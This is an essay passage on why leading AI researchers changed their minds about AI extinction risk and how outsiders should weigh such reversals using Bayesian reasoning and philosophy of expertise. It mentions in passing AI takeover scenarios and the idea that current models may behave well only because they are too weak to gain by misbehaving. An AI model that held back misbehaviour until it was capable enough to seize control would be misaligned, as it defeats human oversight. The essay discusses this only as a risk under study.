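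Russell thinks many of his colleagues are entrenched. He told Ford that he had collected 25 to 30 arguments for ignoring the danger and that none of them made sense. He suspected that some researchers feel threatened by the thought and look for a reason not to think about it, but he called this one of his theories. He had also told GiveWell that researchers had more immediate problems to work on, that the subject sounded like science fiction, and that nobody had a technical framework for studying it. Scientists often leave a question alone, without any self-deception, because they can't see what experiment to do.

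AI researchers as a group had also begun to take AI risk more seriously before ChatGPT. In 2009 a panel of the field's main American society met at Asilomar in California and concluded that powerful AI was too far off to worry about. Deep learning advanced rapidly over the next few years. In 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial".

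Individual researchers reacted to that progress differently. Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Khatchadourian that he had felt there were "gaping holes" in the field 25 years earlier, but no longer did. Only an insider could make that judgement, and he made it eight years before GPT-4. Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted in October 2014 that machines would need at least 20 more years of basic research before they could describe what is in a picture. A month later, Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio said it was only associating objects with words and didn't understand what it saw. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing and that, if so, he was wrong.

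Judea Pearl and Bengio both praised Russell's book, which allows a closer comparison. Pearl, who won the Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities, wrote that it "made me a convert" to Russell's concerns about controlling superintelligent machines. Bengio called it essential reading but didn't raise a public alarm until 2023. Pearl had much less invested in neural networks, so this difference is what one would expect if such investment makes people slower to change their minds. But the comparison covers only two men, and praise on a book cover is weak evidence of a conversion, especially since Pearl didn't have to give anything up.

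### Douglas Hofstadter had no stake in deep learning

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self can arise from lifeless matter. He has thought about minds and machines for more than 60 years, but he didn't build his career on deep learning. He publicly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to *Douglas Hofstadter Changes His Mind on Deep Learning & AI Risk*.

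In June 2023 Douglas Hofstadter described his change of mind in Amy Jo Kim's podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*. He had expected it to take hundreds of years for anything to approach the human mind, and had never imagined that a computer would surpass it. Now he thought AI would soon eclipse humanity and become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. He said it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He didn't know whether AI would destroy humanity but found it conceivable, and he thought about it every day.

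He traces his old view to the computers he programmed when he was young. They were so rigid that a single typing error ruined a program, and he grew up with a feeling for what computers could and couldn't do. Hinton's intuitions about computer speed also dated from early in his career. Neither man needed a motive to go wrong in this way, because experience can go out of date, and this leaves the most experienced people with the most to unlearn.

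Hofstadter also had a technical reason to be surprised. His theory of the self is about loops, but in the networks behind chatbots, signals pass through the layers in one direction. He told Kim he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a one-way network. Readers of the transcript objected that a chatbot does loop in a sense, because it takes in each word it has written before it produces the next. Even if they are right, the chatbots surprised him so much because of his own theory, and he didn't need experience training networks to be alarmed.

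Hofstadter's case shows that someone could understand ChatGPT and GPT-4 as a warning without being immersed in deep learning. It also makes it hard to blame the lateness of the reversals entirely on love of neural networks, because he had no career in deep learning to protect and had still thought human-level AI was extremely distant.

But Hofstadter had something else to protect, his belief that the human mind is profound and very hard to copy. In his 1979 book he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. In May 2014 he told a group of Google AI researchers that he was "terrified". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was there, understood him to fear that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be easy to produce, which is different from fearing that people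 will lose control of AI.

Hofstadter worried in private for at least nine years before he said in public that his beliefs were collapsing. If others also worried privately for years before speaking, the dates of their public statements make them look slower to change than they were. Hofstadter's change was also partial. In the summer of 2023 he still called it "a deep mistake" to treat language models as perfectly reliable authorities about the world, as quoted in The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023).

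### What set off each change?

People are often wrong about what caused their own beliefs, but two checks don't depend on their memory. A trigger has to come before the change. It should also be absent, or at least weaker, at times when the same person's view stayed the same.

New evidence most clearly passes both checks. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter had different employers and different theories of intelligence, yet all three spoke out within a few months of GPT-4's release. Bengio told WNYC Studios that year that the pause letter was a response to the "unexpected and rapid rise" in what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do. Anyone could try ChatGPT, so this evidence was plain to everyone, as the entrenchment hypothesis predicts. Hinton did have earlier access to PaLM, which people outside Google couldn't use in 2022, but he got it through his employer, not his expertise.

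The builders' knowledge affected what they concluded from the evidence. Most users of GPT-4 could see that it was clever, but Bengio's work on deliberate reasoning and Hinton's on brain-like hardware gave them further reasons to find it important.

Chatbots made some alignment researchers less worried. Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple had taken the danger of very capable AI seriously for years, and the models behaved better than they had feared. The builders were surprised by how capable the models were. These reactions don't contradict each other, because evidence changes people's minds when it conflicts with something they were relying on. That may be why LeCun, who never thought fluent language was a good test, did not change his view.

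Bengio finally felt the force of an old argument, but that doesn't explain why he felt it in 2023 and not in 2019. The trigger was probably the arrival of much better AI. Turner is an exception among these cases, since he changed his mind mainly because he found a mistake in an old argument, not because of something a new model did.

The researchers who changed their minds mostly did so before changing jobs or without changing jobs at all. Hinton, Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso left their jobs afterwards, while Bengio and Hofstadter remained professors. LeCun left Meta without changing his views. Retirement probably affects what people say more than what they believe, since Hinton felt freer to speak once he had no employer to consider.

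Russell had been convinced since 2013 that AI might endanger humanity, and in 2014 he had an idea that was the start of a solution. *AI and Uncertainty* describes how it came to him one winter evening during a sabbatical in Paris, as he rode the Metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. He thought that AI should support experiences like this one, although machines have no idea what makes them valuable. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that the danger had been no great shock to him because he had read a lot of science fiction as a child. The sabbatical may have given him time to think, but nothing shows that it changed his view of the danger.

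Concern for family can't by itself explain when Hofstadter or Bengio changed his mind. Hofstadter was already saying in 2014 that he didn't want his children to be "left in the dust". Such concern probably matters more once a person expects the danger sooner, because a danger 200 years away threatens nobody they know.

Respected colleagues help a change of view to spread. Pearl praised Russell for being a leading authority, "unlike outside alarmists and futurists", so he evidently cared who was making the argument. Hofstadter mentioned Hinton's regrets when he described his own fears, although he had worried privately for years. But a colleague's example is clearly not enough, since Bengio read Russell in 2019 without changing his view then, and LeCun has known both Hinton and Bengio for decades without changing his. It also can't explain why the first person in a group changes.

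### Could immersion do both?

Perhaps immersion protects a person's belief that their work is good for the world while also giving them the knowledge that later undermines that belief. Russell likes to illustrate both effects with a story about nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had helped discover how much energy atoms contain, said that anyone who hoped to use it was "talking moonshine". Another physicist, Leo Szilard, read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk because it irritated him, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Both men relied on a deep knowledge of physics, but Szilard was right that the energy could be used.

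Bengio's case fits this mixed explanation best. He set Russell's argument aside because he believed human-level AI was far off, and he was enough of an authority on that question that few people could have changed his mind. When GPT-4 came out, the same expertise let him see what its progress implied, and he signed the pause letter less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

A protective belief explains less in Hinton's case, because his remarks in 2015 show that he was already partly aware of the danger. His expertise did help change his estimate of what digital systems could do.

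Alignment researchers would have reason to protect the belief that AI is very dangerous. Turner gave up theorems he had worked on for thousands of hours, and he could see what was wrong with them partly because he knew them so well. His case is good evidence that immersion in the arguments can help a person overturn them. But he still worried about misuse and AI agents, so he didn't have to conclude that the whole field was pointless.

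The mixed explanation is worth believing only if it rules out some outcomes, and as it stands, it fits all of them. If a researcher changes her mind, we can say her knowledge outweighed her attachment to her work, and if she doesn't, we can say the attachment was stronger.

The explanation implies that builders should be slower to accept the danger than colleagues who know as much but have less at stake. A survey could test this by comparing machine learning researchers whose work goes directly into the most advanced models with those who work on something else, such as weather forecasting. It would ask both groups for their conditional risk before and after an event like the attack on Hugging Face. If both groups start at 5% and the weather researchers' estimate rises to 10% but the builders' only to 6%, that would suggest that the builders' attachment to their work is making them slower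 to accept the danger. If both estimates rise to 10%, the protective half of the explanation is probably wrong.

The survey would have to follow the same individuals over time, since builders who become worried may leave. It should also ask people in advance which events would change their minds. Otherwise, anyone who stays calm after an event can say it was irrelevant, and anyone who disagrees can call them entrenched.

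The other half of the explanation implies that people who build AI should foresee its abilities better than outsiders do. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives this some support, since its experts underestimated AI's test scores by less than the superforecasters did. If outsiders start to forecast AI's abilities as well as its builders do, there will be little reason to think the builders' knowledge gave them special insight.

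## How much should an outsider infer from a reversal?

Someone who relies on Geoffrey Hinton's judgement of AI risk has two opinions to choose from. In 2018 he told people to worry about nuclear war and engineered viruses rather than AI, and in 2023 he said AI might wipe out humanity. Bennington (2020) points out in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* that an expert who changes his mind disagrees with his earlier self, and often with most of his colleagues too. An outsider who can't tell which of two experts is right will have the same trouble choosing between one expert's earlier and later opinions.

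### The earlier self and the later one

The later self usually deserves more trust because it usually knows more. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga discusses when you should defer completely to an adviser, including your own future self. Roughly, you should do so if the adviser has all your evidence and you trust how they reason from it. A future self who has forgotten something important or whose judgement has got worse doesn't qualify.

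By this standard, Hinton's later view of the timeline is better than his earlier one, because in 2023 he still had the evidence he had in 2018 and had also seen a language model explain jokes. His later view of whether AI would take over has a smaller advantage, because he had less new evidence about that.

Alex Turner had much the same evidence about reward before and after his reversal, so his disagreement with his earlier self is more like an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads what each diner owes for a meal. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, since neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake. But if one friend can point to an error in the other's sum, that friend has a reason to favor their own answer. Turner pointed to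 such an error when he explained what his earlier self had got wrong about reward.

Yoshua Bengio's case is harder, because he says his earlier self fell for motivated reasoning. If that is true, it is a strong reason to discount what he said in 2018. It is also a reason, though a weak one, to discount what he says now, because people are bad at noticing their own biases and he may be missing one again. Bennington cites a 2012 study by Keith Stanovich and colleagues in which more intelligent people were, if anything, more inclined to think that bias affects others more than themselves.

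Carlsmith generally trusts his later self about AI because that self will have seen more. He makes an exception for cases like a fear of flying, where knowing that you will panic on the plane is no reason to raise your estimate of the chance of a crash today. He also thinks that someone who would believe a more frightened future self should be equally ready to believe a calmer one.

### How far can a rational estimate move?

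An outsider can also look at the size of the change, which takes no knowledge of AI. A rational credence has no predictable drift, meaning that its present value equals the average of its possible later values, weighted by how likely each one is. Carlsmith illustrates this with an election. You are 99% sure that Donald Trump has won, and you are about to open a newspaper that will tell you. Your estimate will probably rise, but the average change is zero, because there is a 99% chance that it rises by one point and a 1% chance that it falls by 99 points.

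This is why a credence has at most a 1 in x chance of ever growing by a factor of x. Say a researcher gives AI catastrophe a probability of 1%. If she had a 20% chance of reaching 10% later, those futures alone would bring her average to 2%, even if her credence fell to zero in all the others. The most she can allow is

10% chance × 10% credence = 1%

2% chance × 50% credence = 1%

So a credence of 1% has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

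Anyone who puts the risk very low should also be very confident that they won't later raise their estimate by much. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should think they have at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%.

A researcher who goes from 1% to 50% may simply have been careless with the first number. Carlsmith imagines pressing someone for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10^50, then correct it to one in 10^40. Their estimate has grown by a factor of ten billion in a few seconds, without any new evidence. He thinks people who do this should say "oops" and adopt the better number, because staying consistent with a careless estimate only prolongs the mistake.

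Economists have turned the no-drift principle into a test of whether people update rationally. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures a belief's movement by adding up the squares of its changes in probability, and its uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the current probability. Uncertainty is greatest when p is 50%. If people update rationally, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should on average be getting closer to certainty.

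Take the researcher at 1% again, and give her a 10% chance of moving to 10% and a 90% chance of moving to zero.

| New credence | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Movement minus fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.0081 | −0.0801 | +0.0882 |
| 0% | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | −0.0098 |
| Average | | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0 |

If she ends up at 10%, she has done nothing wrong, even though moving a lot and becoming less certain looks like a failure. Movement and gains in certainty match only on average, so the test needs many people or many questions, and one person's ordinary path can't fail it.

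A large change in someone's stated probability can suggest that they weren't updating rationally. A rational person who starts at 5% reaches 100% at most 5% of the time, so someone who does it probably wasn't updating rationally. A jump from 1% to 50% is even more suspicious, because it should happen at most 2% of the time. But this reasoning only works for a person the outsider picked in advance. Among 1,000 rational experts who start at 1%, as many as 20 could reach 50%, and journalists would interview those 20.

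Taken alone, a belief that hardly moves can never fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each quiet day makes an observer slightly more confident that he will win, and if no gaffe comes, she reaches certainty in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing. Yann LeCun could be updating rationally each time another year passes without disaster, so the steadiness of his view doesn't by itself show that he is entrenched.

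The two economists also applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters, who made predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters who changed their beliefs a lot on one question tended to do so on others. A reversal is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from someone who often reverses.

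### What one reversal is worth

An outsider might give a 10% probability to the claim that advanced AI is very dangerous, and pick one expert who isn't worried. The outsider thinks the expert has a 30% chance of reversing over the next few years if the claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. These numbers are invented, but they aren't far from the rough guess of 5% a year, which comes to about 19% over four years.

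If the expert reverses, the likelihood ratio is 30% ÷ 10%, or 3. Your new probability is

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.03 ÷ 0.12 = 25%

That is a substantial change to make because of one person's decision. If the expert doesn't reverse, the ratio is 70% ÷ 90%, or about 0.78, and your probability falls to 8%. An outsider who counts reversals as evidence must also count the experts who didn't change their minds.

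Most people don't pick an expert in advance. They hear about one who has reversed, out of many who might have. If there are 20 such experts and all you learn is that at least one of them reversed, the calculation changes:

P(at least one reverses, if AI is very dangerous) = 1 − 0.7^20 ≈ 99.9%

P(at least one reverses, if it isn't) = 1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 87.8%

The ratio is now only 1.14, and your 10% rises to about 11%. You would very probably have heard such a story whether or not AI is dangerous. With 200 experts, you would be practically certain to hear one, so it would be almost no evidence either way.

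A full count can even change the direction of the evidence. If you learn that exactly one of the 20 reversed and the other 19 did not, your probability should fall to about 0.3%, because you would have expected six reversals if AI were very dangerous and two if it weren't. On these numbers, at least four of the 20 have to reverse before you should be more worried than when you started. (This treats the experts as independent, which makes the result look more decisive than it would be.)

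*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A news story about one expert out of many reversing their view is weak evidence, so readers will probably make too much of it.

The three Turing laureates seem to avoid the problem, because anyone could have named them as a group in 2019, before two of them reversed. Each reversal has a ratio of 3, and LeCun's refusal to change has a ratio of 0.78. If the three men are independent, the combined ratio is

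3 × 3 × 0.78 = 7

which would raise your 10% to about 44%. But people ask about the trio largely because two of its members reversed, so some selection effect remains. The assumption of independence is a bigger problem.

### When one event moves everybody

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of several experts to believe, and whether the number of experts on each side should matter. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The agreement of a hundred followers adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

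He proves this with likelihood ratios. Applied to Hinton and Bengio, the ratio for both reversals is the ratio for Hinton's multiplied by

P(Bengio reverses, given that Hinton has and AI is very dangerous) ÷ P(Bengio reverses, given that Hinton has and AI isn't)

If Bengio would have followed Hinton regardless, this second factor is 1 and Bengio's reversal adds nothing. The factor would also be 1 if Bengio had only a 40% chance of following Hinton, as long as that chance was the same whether Hinton was right or wrong. The factor therefore depends on whether Bengio would have noticed if Hinton had made a mistake.

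Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. The expert may reach the conclusion by a separate route, as when two witnesses see the same event from different windows. Or the expert may hear the first one's reasons, look for flaws in them and find none. Bengio's reversal has some of both. He went public before Hinton did, and he later adopted Hinton's argument about digital systems after thinking about it for himself.

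In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. At the least, whether the principle applies seems to depend on how people became followers. If they chose their guru from several candidates because this one kept being right, the size of the following is some evidence of the guru's reliability. But gurus also attract followers by being charming, so simply counting followers still isn't enough.

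Hinton and Bengio weren't following each other's lead, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had a similar effect on both of them. Their agreement therefore gives an outsider some protection against one of them misreading the evidence, but none against the shared evidence being misleading.

A small model shows how much this matters. Say that a startling new AI system has a 30% chance of appearing within a few years if AI is very dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. If it appears, each expert has a two-in-three chance of reversing, and otherwise none of them does. The probability that exactly two of three experts reverse is then

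30% × 4/9 ≈ 13.3% if AI is very dangerous

10% × 4/9 ≈ 4.4% if it isn't

The likelihood ratio is 3, the same as for a single expert, so your estimate rises from 10% to 25% instead of 44%. The ratio would still be 3 if 200 of 300 experts reversed. Their reactions are evidence that the system appeared, but beyond that they depend on the experts' personalities and not on how dangerous AI is, so however many experts reverse, their reversals count as roughly one independent observation.

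This is only roughly true, because Hinton and Bengio each judged the chatbots against his own research, and either could have concluded that GPT-4 was less important than it looked. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the system was a big step, and the right answer in this example is between 25% and 44%, probably nearer to 25%.

Outsiders have also seen evidence that prompted these reversals. Anyone who became more worried after using GPT-4 in 2023 has already taken that evidence into account, and would count it twice by also giving full weight to Hinton's reaction to GPT-4.

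The ratio also depends on the question. In the model, a startling system is more likely to appear if AI is very dangerous. That is reasonable if "dangerous" includes "coming soon", but much less so for the conditional risk, because an impressive chatbot could arrive just as easily in a world where superhuman AI would be easy to control. For the conditional risk, the ratio for GPT-4's appearance is close to 1, and so is the ratio for any reversal that was only a reaction to it.

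Optimistic reversals have the same weakness. Adrià Garriga-Alonso and David Dalrymple both reacted to the good behaviour of a few recent models from the same few companies. If those models behave well only because they are too weak to gain anything by misbehaving, both men could be wrong for the same reason.

### Testimony against interest

People tend to believe a witness who has nothing to gain, and to believe one who has something to lose even more. Goldman lists interests and biases among five kinds of evidence about experts, along with their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and their track records. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. (Companies may also have tested more promising drugs, so bias needn't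 explain the whole gap.) An unfavourable result from a company-funded study is therefore surprising and deserves attention.

But a sacrifice makes testimony more convincing only if it would have deterred people who were wrong more than people who were right. Without the sacrifice, an expert might have a 30% chance of reversing if the new view is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If the sacrifice lowers those chances to 15% and 5%, the ratio is still 3. If it lowers them to 20% and 2%, because only strong evidence would persuade someone to make it, the ratio is 10, and your initial 10% probability that the new view is right rises to about 53%. For an expert who would benefit from reversing, the chances might be 40% and 30%, which would raise your 10% only to about 13%.

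Each of the main reversals had costs and benefits.

| | Gave up | Gained, then or later |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | His job at Google, at 75; the view that he could ignore the threat | Freedom to speak and a worldwide audience |
| Bengio | Research he loved; the belief that it was good for the world | Influence on governments; for LawZero, $30 million from donors in 2025 and CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany in 2026 |
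| Turner | The importance of theorems he had spent thousands of hours on | Relief from arguments that had made him pessimistic |
| Garriga-Alonso | His reason for doing his job, and then the job | Freedom to work on something else |
| Dalrymple | The main assumption of the £59 million programme he ran | A new project that he believes in |

Hinton gave up less than the headlines implied, since he might have retired soon anyway and says he has no regrets. Bengio probably gave up more, because he had to abandon a flattering view of his own work. Most of what he gained came after he first changed his mind, so it can't explain the change. But it makes his continued alarm less informative, because if he reversed again, his organisation would lose its purpose and he would lose many people's trust.

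The optimists' reversals also went against their professional interests. A safety researcher who says alignment is going well makes their own job look less necessary and may lose friends who still think the world is in danger. Turner's case is the strongest because he attacked his own best-known work and published the core of his argument before he joined Google DeepMind.

What people want to believe complicates the comparison. Nearly everyone strongly wants to believe that AI won't kill them, so wishful thinking would tend to make people less worried. Bengio looked for people who could reassure him and came away unconvinced, which makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation of his later view. But people who work on preventing a catastrophe may also want to feel that their work is important. It is hard to say which wish was stronger in Dalrymple or Garriga-Alonso.

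A sacrifice can also be a bid for attention. Bennington discusses the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who accepted ridicule from his colleagues for suggesting that an object in the solar system might be an alien craft. Loeb may have been so impressed by the evidence that he didn't mind the ridicule, or he may have enjoyed being famous, and his behavior would look like courage to an outsider in either case.

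Bennington therefore suggests four checks on an expert who has changed their mind. The expert should still use the same terms and standards of evidence as other experts, should appear to have changed their mind because of evidence, should have no bias that better explains the change, and should go on to make successful predictions.

His good example is Georg Rheticus, a mathematician who believed that the Sun and planets circle the Earth. In 1539 Rheticus travelled to Poland to learn about Copernicus's theory, and within four months he was convinced. He then explained his reasons in detail to his old teacher, who hadn't changed his mind. The bad example is C. C. Little, an American cancer scientist who wrote in 1944 that it was unwise to fill the lungs repeatedly with tobacco particles. He later became scientific director of the tobacco industry's research committee, and by 1960 he no longer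 agreed with his warning. He argued in court that living smokers without cancer proved that smoking and cancer had no connection in their case. Other scientists didn't mean that by a cause.

Rheticus is easy to admire now that everyone knows the Earth moves. In 1540 an outsider would have seen a young enthusiast who had spent a few months with a charismatic older man. Bennington answers that Rheticus was well respected and gave good reasons, but an outsider at the time would have struggled to judge those reasons. Bennington's check on later predictions is more useful to an outsider who can wait for the results.

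None of the AI reversals looks like Little's, which came after he was hired. Hinton left his employer after he changed his mind. The AI cases are harder to judge on predictions. Goldman notes that a novice can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Outsiders can now check what Hinton said about radiologists and language models in the same way. His record on those is mixed, and no one has a record of predicting what superhuman AI will do.

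### Why converts persuade

If converts are convincing because of what they gave up, people should rate them as more trustworthy. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, using the case of Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops. He later defended them, and explained why in a 2013 talk to farmers in Oxford.

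The researchers made three videos from the talk and divided 727 American adults among them. In one, Lynas described only the benefits of the crops, such as needing less insecticide. In another, he also mentioned that he used to oppose them. In the third, he explained how he changed his mind, partly by noticing that he accepted the science on climate change but not on crops.

The two videos about Lynas's conversion changed people's attitudes more than the plain argument did. Viewers' ratings of his arguments accounted for the difference, but their ratings of his credibility didn't. Lyons and colleagues think that hearing an environmentalist defend these crops surprised people into listening more carefully. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose director was one of the researchers, Lyons also credits the way Lynas presented his old beliefs and then refuted them.

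This is one experiment about one speaker, on a subject most Americans know little about. The ratings also can't establish causation, because being persuaded may itself lead people to call an argument strong. Earlier studies gave more support to the idea that people trust converts. In a 1973 study, listeners found speakers who had broken with their organisation's position more trustworthy than speakers who defended it. In a 1975 study, listeners preferred to hear a message against drinking from a reformed alcoholic rather than a lifelong abstainer.

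A later experiment on COVID-19 vaccines found a mixture of the two. In *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues gave unvaccinated Americans a message from either someone who had refused the vaccine and then changed their mind, or someone who had always meant to get it after being infected. The converts improved attitudes to the vaccine more, but didn't directly reduce resistance to getting it. The University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations* reports that the most hesitant people first noticed that the convert was like them and then found the argument stronger. If people respond to warnings about AI in the same way, Hinton's and Bengio's should most affect other people who build neural networks.

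These experiments measured persuasion, not accuracy. People may have good reason to find a talk more persuasive when it answers their objections, in which case Lynas's viewers reacted sensibly. But a good conversion story may also make an ordinary argument sound better than it is. One precaution is to imagine the same argument coming from someone who has always believed it. Hinton's point that copies of a network can share what they learn would be just as strong from an engineer who has worried about AI since 2005, while his remark that he is having trouble sleeping is persuasive mostly because of who he is.

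### Do opposite reversals cancel?

In the simplest case, opposite reversals cancel out. If a builder's becoming worried has a likelihood ratio of 3, and an alignment researcher's ceasing to worry has a ratio of 1/3, the two multiply to 1 and your 10% estimate stays the same.

Real reversals rarely cancel so neatly, because the people who reversed were often answering different questions. Hinton mainly came to think that powerful AI would arrive sooner, and Garriga-Alonso came to think that developers could probably align it. Both could be right. Say that a shorter timeline raises the chance of superhuman AI within 20 years from 20% to 80%, and that better news about alignment cuts the conditional risk from 20% to 10%. The total risk goes from

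0.20 × 20% = 4% to 0.80 × 10% = 8%

The outsider's estimate has doubled from 4% to 8%, even though one expert became more worried and the other less. It would have stayed at 4% if the outsider had assumed that the two reversals cancelled out.

Counting the reversals in each direction can also mislead. Bennington suggests looking at whether experts mostly convert one way, but that depends on how many held each view to begin with. In a field with 90 unworried and 10 worried researchers, nine of the unworried might become worried and three of the worried might relax. Three times as many people would have become worried as relaxed, even though only 10% of the unworried changed their minds, compared with 30% of the worried. Before 2023 there were far more AI researchers than alignment researchers, so a long list of newly worried AI researchers isn't in itself a sign that the evidence favours worry.

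The direction of a reversal matters less than where it ends. Dalrymple became much more optimistic and in January 2026 put the chance of extinction from AI at 5–8%. Hinton became much more pessimistic and puts it at 10–20%, so their estimates now differ by a factor of about two. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%. A sceptic with that estimate who respects Dalrymple's judgement should become more worried after his optimistic reversal, because his new estimate is still far higher than theirs.

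If experts updated perfectly, an outsider would need only their latest estimate, because it would already reflect everything they had learned. Since they don't, their earlier estimates also give some information about how they reason, such as whether they overreact to news or keep their old views too long. Carlsmith mentions a more innocent reason for swings, which he got from Katja Grace. People may only be able to keep some of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimates go up and down depending on which part they are thinking about. If so, an average of someone's estimates over several years may be a better guide than the latest one.

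### When the reasons are enough

Sometimes an outsider can ignore the reversal. Turner's argument about reward rests on a short formula that a reader with some mathematics can understand. Once the reader has checked that the formula describes the training method and that the conclusion follows, it hardly matters who made the argument or that he used to believe the opposite.

This can be put in the same terms as Goldman's proof. A reversal adds evidence only if

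P(the expert reverses, given these reasons and that AI is very dangerous) ÷ P(the expert reverses, given these reasons and that it isn't)

differs from 1. If the stated reasons fully explain why the expert changed, and you can judge them as well as the expert can, the ratio is 1. You have already counted the reasons, and the reversal has no further weight.

You might have judged the arguments badly, though. In Christensen's restaurant example, a friend's answer is useful even to someone who has already added up the bill, because anyone can make a mistake. Similarly, if an expert finds an argument convincing, that is some evidence that you haven't overlooked an obvious flaw. But an expert who has always found it convincing gives you nearly the same check as one who has just changed their mind.

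Converts may have a small advantage from having believed both sides. Bennington argues that some evidence is easier to appreciate from inside a view, so a convert can compare the two positions better than someone who has only held one. But a person can understand a view well without holding it, as the participants in the 2023 study did when they restated each other's arguments. Many converts also describe their old opinions unfairly, as Bengio may have done when he reduced his to motivated reasoning.

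Dalrymple's reversal is at the other extreme from Turner's. An outsider can't check the evidence that convinced him and can only decide how far to trust his impressions, so his change of mind still counts as testimony, though it carries little weight.

Hinton's reversal rests partly on how fast two computers can share what they have learned, and anyone can check that arithmetic. Few people can judge whether this sharing will make machines more intelligent than people, and his fifty years of work give his opinion on that some extra weight. His further claim that AI will probably take over depends on assumptions about goals and power, which he has studied for much less time. An outsider should give his arguments for that claim more weight than the fact that he changed his mind.
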